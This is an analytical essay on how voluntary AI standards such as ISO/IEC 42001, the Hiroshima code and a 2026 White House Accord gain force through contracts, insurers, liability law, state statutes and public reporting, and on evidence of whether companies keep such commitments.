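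A draft can still influence companies that expect it to become law. Workday, an American supplier of personnel software, already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the Sunday Times column presents Workday's head of corporate affairs as effectively endorsing South Africa's approach. His support is unsurprising, since a company that has paid for a certificate benefits when a government names the standard.

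### Contracts between firms

Private buyers can impose standards too. A contract that requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate makes the standard legally binding on the supplier, but only the customer can enforce it. An applicant treated unfairly by the supplier's software has no rights under the contract.

Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* claims that ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard, has become a requirement in large companies' buying reviews. Bright Defense sells compliance services and gives no figures, so this is weak evidence of how common the requirement is. A firmer example is Microsoft, which added AI requirements to its supplier programme in 2024 and accepts an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as one form of assurance.

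The effect depends on bargaining power. Microsoft can require a certificate from a small software firm, but that firm can't make demands of the developer whose model its software runs on. Contracts therefore put the most pressure on the suppliers least able to refuse, who may not be the ones creating the largest risks.

Legislators also limit what contracts can do. On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a law on automated decisions that voids contract clauses indemnifying a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). An employer there will no longer be able to make its software supplier pay for discrimination the employer committed. From January 2027 the same law requires developers to document their systems' intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations, and to tell customers about material updates. Careful buyers would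 have asked for most of this in their contracts, but the law will also provide it to small employers with no bargaining power.

### Financial supervisors and insurers

Bank supervisors often prefer guidance to rules. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve told banks to have independent staff check the models they use for decisions such as lending. The guidance is not law, and in 2021 the banking regulators confirmed that examiners can't penalise a bank merely for departing from guidance. But examiners can still criticise unsafe practices, and banks mostly find it easier to follow the guidance than to argue. Banks then press their suppliers for documentation, because they can't check a supplier's model without it.

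Guidance of this kind can fall behind the technology. The Federal Reserve's 2026 model risk guidance, SR 26-2, leaves out generative and agentic AI, according to Monitaur, a company that sells AI governance software. A bank would have detailed advice from supervisors on a conventional credit-scoring model but not on an AI agent that answers customers and moves their money. The bank's general duties to operate safely still apply to both.

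State insurance regulators in the United States have moved closer to routine checks on insurers' use of AI. Their association, the NAIC, published a model bulletin in December 2023 asking insurers to keep a written AI programme, which can draw on NIST's framework. In 2026 the regulators piloted an evaluation tool with four sets of questions and planned to introduce it nationwide in November, according to Monitaur. If examiners ask every insurer the same questions, they will easily identify those without a programme.

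Insurers can also encourage companies to follow a standard by offering them lower premiums or more cover. AIUC, an American start-up, launched in July 2025 with its own standard for AI agents, audits against that standard, and insurance for companies that pass. This could give companies a strong incentive to meet the standard if their customers began to demand insured products. But insurers need records of past losses to price cover well, and there are few for AI. Some prefer to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A company whose insurer uses such a clause gets no better terms on that policy for making its generative AI safer.

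### Negligence and broken promises

In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what careful companies do. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided if they had received weather warnings on working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care but does not settle the question, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device.

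If a rejected applicant sued the maker of a hiring tool, the applicant's lawyer could argue that a careful company would have followed ISO/IEC 42001, and the maker could present its certificate in reply. Neither the argument nor the certificate would decide the case, and the certificate would be fairly weak evidence of care because the standard sets no required level of fairness. No court appears to have treated ISO/IEC 42001 as the measure of reasonable care. A judgment would come years after the harm, and many people who lose a job interview have too little at stake to sue.

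Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). They have to defend their own conduct, including the care they took, and records kept under a recognised standard would help them do so.

A company that says it follows a voluntary standard risks legal action if the claim is false. US law forbids deceptive commercial practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that misrepresent what they do. In 2016 the FTC brought a case against Very Incognito Technologies, a maker of handheld vaporisers, whose website said it took part in the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a voluntary certification scheme of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. The company had never been certified. It settled and agreed not to make such claims again.

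The company did not have to join the privacy scheme, and it would have been in no trouble if it had said nothing. Deception law is a weak way to enforce pledges because it punishes false statements, so a cautious lawyer will advise a company to promise less or to use vaguer words. "We aim to test our models thoroughly" is much harder to prove false than "an outside laboratory tests every model before release". The FTC also decides which cases to bring, and the vaporiser company did not have to pay a fine.

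### Legal defences in Texas and Colorado

Legislators can reward companies for following a voluntary framework by giving them a legal defence if something goes wrong. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company whose cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO/IEC 27000 series, has a defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach.

Texas appears to be the only state with a general AI law in force that offers something similar. *H.B. No. 149* (Texas Legislature, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and overrides city rules on AI. Under the law, a court may not find a company liable if the company discovered the violation through an internal review process and substantially complies with NIST's risk profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify.

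The defence has limited value because a company that finds the violation by testing its system, or through a customer's complaint, has the same protection without following any framework. The state's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a company could correct but does not, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each that it cannot correct.

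The Texas law's duties are also narrow. It bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect on a protected group is not enough to prove that intent. A hiring tool that ranked disabled applicants too low because of poor training data would therefore probably not break the law. Its maker would have little need for a defence there, though the employer might still be liable under federal employment law.

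Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have created a stronger incentive, because it combined a duty to take reasonable care against discrimination with protection for companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and in April Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The state repealed the act in May, before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027 and focuses on documentation, disclosure and human review. The new law drops both the duty of care and the protection for following a framework, according to a guide by the compliance company GLACIS (2026).

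A company that had sought an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mainly for its legal value in Colorado would have lost that value before being able to use it. The certificate might still win customers, and the work done to earn it would help with the new documentation duties. But the loss gives companies a reason to be careful about investing in a standard because of one state's law.

### From pledges to statute

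In July and September 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, and at the Seoul summit in 2024 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. On 29 September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, a law that requires a similar framework. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish information about their risks and report critical safety incidents, and those with over $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties. The largest developers must also explain how they take national and international standards into account. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*.

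New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes all three laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires safety audits. Voluntary practice made these laws easier to pass because legislators could point out that the leading companies had already promised to do much of what the laws required.

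California requires a large developer to write its own framework and comply with it, but lets the developer choose what to commit to. A company that had pledged to pause development at a certain level of capability could revise that commitment if it published the change and its reasons. Because the law makes these commitments binding, copying a voluntary practice into law can make companies more careful about what they volunteer.

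State AI laws may also not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those that conflict with federal policy. The laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress blocks them.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after California's law, the federal government returned to voluntary pledges. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI, with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: monitoring their models for dangerous abilities and preventing them from hacking other systems, having an internal team check those controls, hiring an independent external auditor or evaluator, and having an independent board committee receive the reports.

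The layers resemble the division of responsibilities in the EU's code, but the reports go to each company's board and no regulator oversees them. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories accept that it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor.

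CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the administration and the companies added dates. The table shows what an outsider could learn from each.

| Commitment | Date | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Little, because many developers already have such teams |
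| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name and independence, if the company publishes them |
| Announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company made the announcement, and how specific it was |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | 31 January 2027 | The standards themselves, if the companies publish them |
| Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether the committee met, if the company discloses it |

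The dates make the Accord more precise than the 2023 commitments but no more binding. Journalists will be able to ask six companies the same questions in January. A company that missed a date would face embarrassment and perhaps an angry president, which may matter more than a small fine to Nvidia or SpaceX, given their interest in export licences and government contracts.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) raises an antitrust concern. The Accord's signatories promise to meet regularly to establish standards, and competitors that agree on common rules can face antitrust claims. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Formal standards bodies reduce this risk through open membership and published procedures, which a private meeting of six companies lacks. The law firm also links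 the Accord's audits to new California laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors. If the companies chose auditors validated in California, state law would give the federal pledge some support.

### Counting participants

The simplest way to judge whether voluntary standards matter is to count the organisations that use them. For management standards, the usual source is the ISO Survey, a yearly count of valid certificates by country, standard and sector. Public figures do not make clear how many companies hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or where they are. From 2025 ISO compiles the survey from IAF CertSearch, a database of accredited certificates, and users have to log in to download it.

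The new method will make the figures more reliable but will leave out unaccredited certificates and any that a certifier has not uploaded. A count by country also shows where certificate holders are based, which can differ from where people use their products. Workday's certificate, for instance, relates to software that employers use in many countries. A certificate may also cover only one part of a company. ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard on information security, gives an idea of what success would look like. Companies held more than 70,000 certificates for it in 2022, 17 years after its first publication.

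The OECD built a public reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct at the G7's request and launched it in February 2025. Organisations describe how they carry out the code's eleven actions, and the OECD publishes their reports in full. It received 25 in the first year, which the French business site Alliancy called a modest result in *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*.

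In late May 2026 the OECD introduced a simpler version of the Hiroshima reporting framework, with more tick-box questions, and made it clearer that small firms and companies that only use AI could take part. It received 31 reports between June and September (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026, *Inside AI risk management*). More than 50 organisations had pledged to report when the new version came out, so at least 20 had not done so by the end of September. The *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page originally set a 1 September deadline for the next analysis, but the OECD will now include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

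The rise from 25 to 31 is hard to interpret, because the framework now invites a different mix of organisations. Those that pledged to report included Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and also a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. Reports from the school and the transport operator may be useful to similar organisations, but they are weak evidence of whether the code restrains the developers the G7 wrote it for, those building the most advanced models.

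Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) found that 20 of those 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and memory an agent can use. This suggests a weakness in current practice, since an agent's access to other systems determines much of the damage it can do. But the finding relies on the organisations' own descriptions, so the count would miss an organisation that assesses the whole system but forgot to mention it, and would include one that rarely follows the practice it described.

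### The Cross-Border Privacy Rules

The privacy scheme in the vaporiser case shows how slowly a voluntary certificate can spread when it brings few benefits. APEC's leaders endorsed the Cross-Border Privacy Rules in 2011 to let companies prove, through an approved certifier, that they protect the personal data they move between countries. Nine economies joined, including the United States, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. By 2025 only around a hundred companies held a certificate, most of them American. The participating governments have since moved the scheme to a separate forum that countries outside the region can join.

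The number is probably small because the certificate is of limited use. Japan and Singapore accept it as a legal basis for sending personal data abroad, but a certified company still has to follow the privacy law of each country it works in. Most customers ask instead for ISO/IEC 27001, which covers security more broadly and which buyers in any country are likely to recognise.

The comparison is imperfect because companies can use ISO/IEC 27001 for many purposes and the privacy rules for only one. It still suggests that a regional AI certificate, such as the safety seal reported in Southeast Asia, would attract few companies unless governments gave it legal effect or large buyers required it. ISO/IEC 42001 has better prospects because certifiers can sell it to their existing ISO/IEC 27001 customers.

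### Scoring companies against their promises

Researchers have tried to measure whether companies keep their voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had made the 2023 commitments, including those that joined later. They broke the eight commitments into detailed criteria and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%.

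The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study measures disclosure more than conduct, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights. A low score is clearer evidence of a broken promise when the commitment was to disclose something, such as a model's capabilities and limitations.

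*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of the safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a level of capability at which they would pause development. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 documents would have scored 52%.

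The criteria are demanding, and someone who doubted that AI risks can be expressed in numbers would reject several of them. The study also assesses documents rather than conduct, and a company could ignore an excellent framework or take precautions that it never wrote down. Even so, the companies agreed in the Seoul commitments to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, and most frameworks fall short of that because they lack clear ones.

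### Whether companies would have acted the same way anyway

None of these figures shows that a voluntary text changed what a company did. OpenAI may have scored 83% because it signed the White House commitments, or it may have signed because it was already doing most of what they required. Companies choose which texts to join, and those with large safety teams can join with little extra effort, so comparing signatories with other companies would overstate the effect of signing. Comparing companies' behavior over time would not isolate that effect either, because public concern, new laws and more capable models also changed what companies did in the same years.

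Studies of environmental standards give clearer evidence of whether voluntary standards change how firms behave. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a code the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster. They tracked chemical plants' toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 and found that members' plants improved no faster than others, and possibly more slowly. At the time, the code had no outside audits or effective penalties. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires outside audits for certification. After accounting for the possibility that cleaner plants were more likely to join, they found that certified plants cut their emissions faster than they would have without certification.

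Together, the two studies suggest that outside audits matter, which is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001 but less so for the Hiroshima code, whose reports nobody audits. However, the studies cover different programmes and periods, and their lesson for AI is limited. US law requires large chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, so researchers could measure results without relying on voluntary disclosures, but AI has no comparable public measure of harm. The incident reports that California, New York and Illinois now require could become one if the states published them in enough detail to compare companies, including those that signed no voluntary code.
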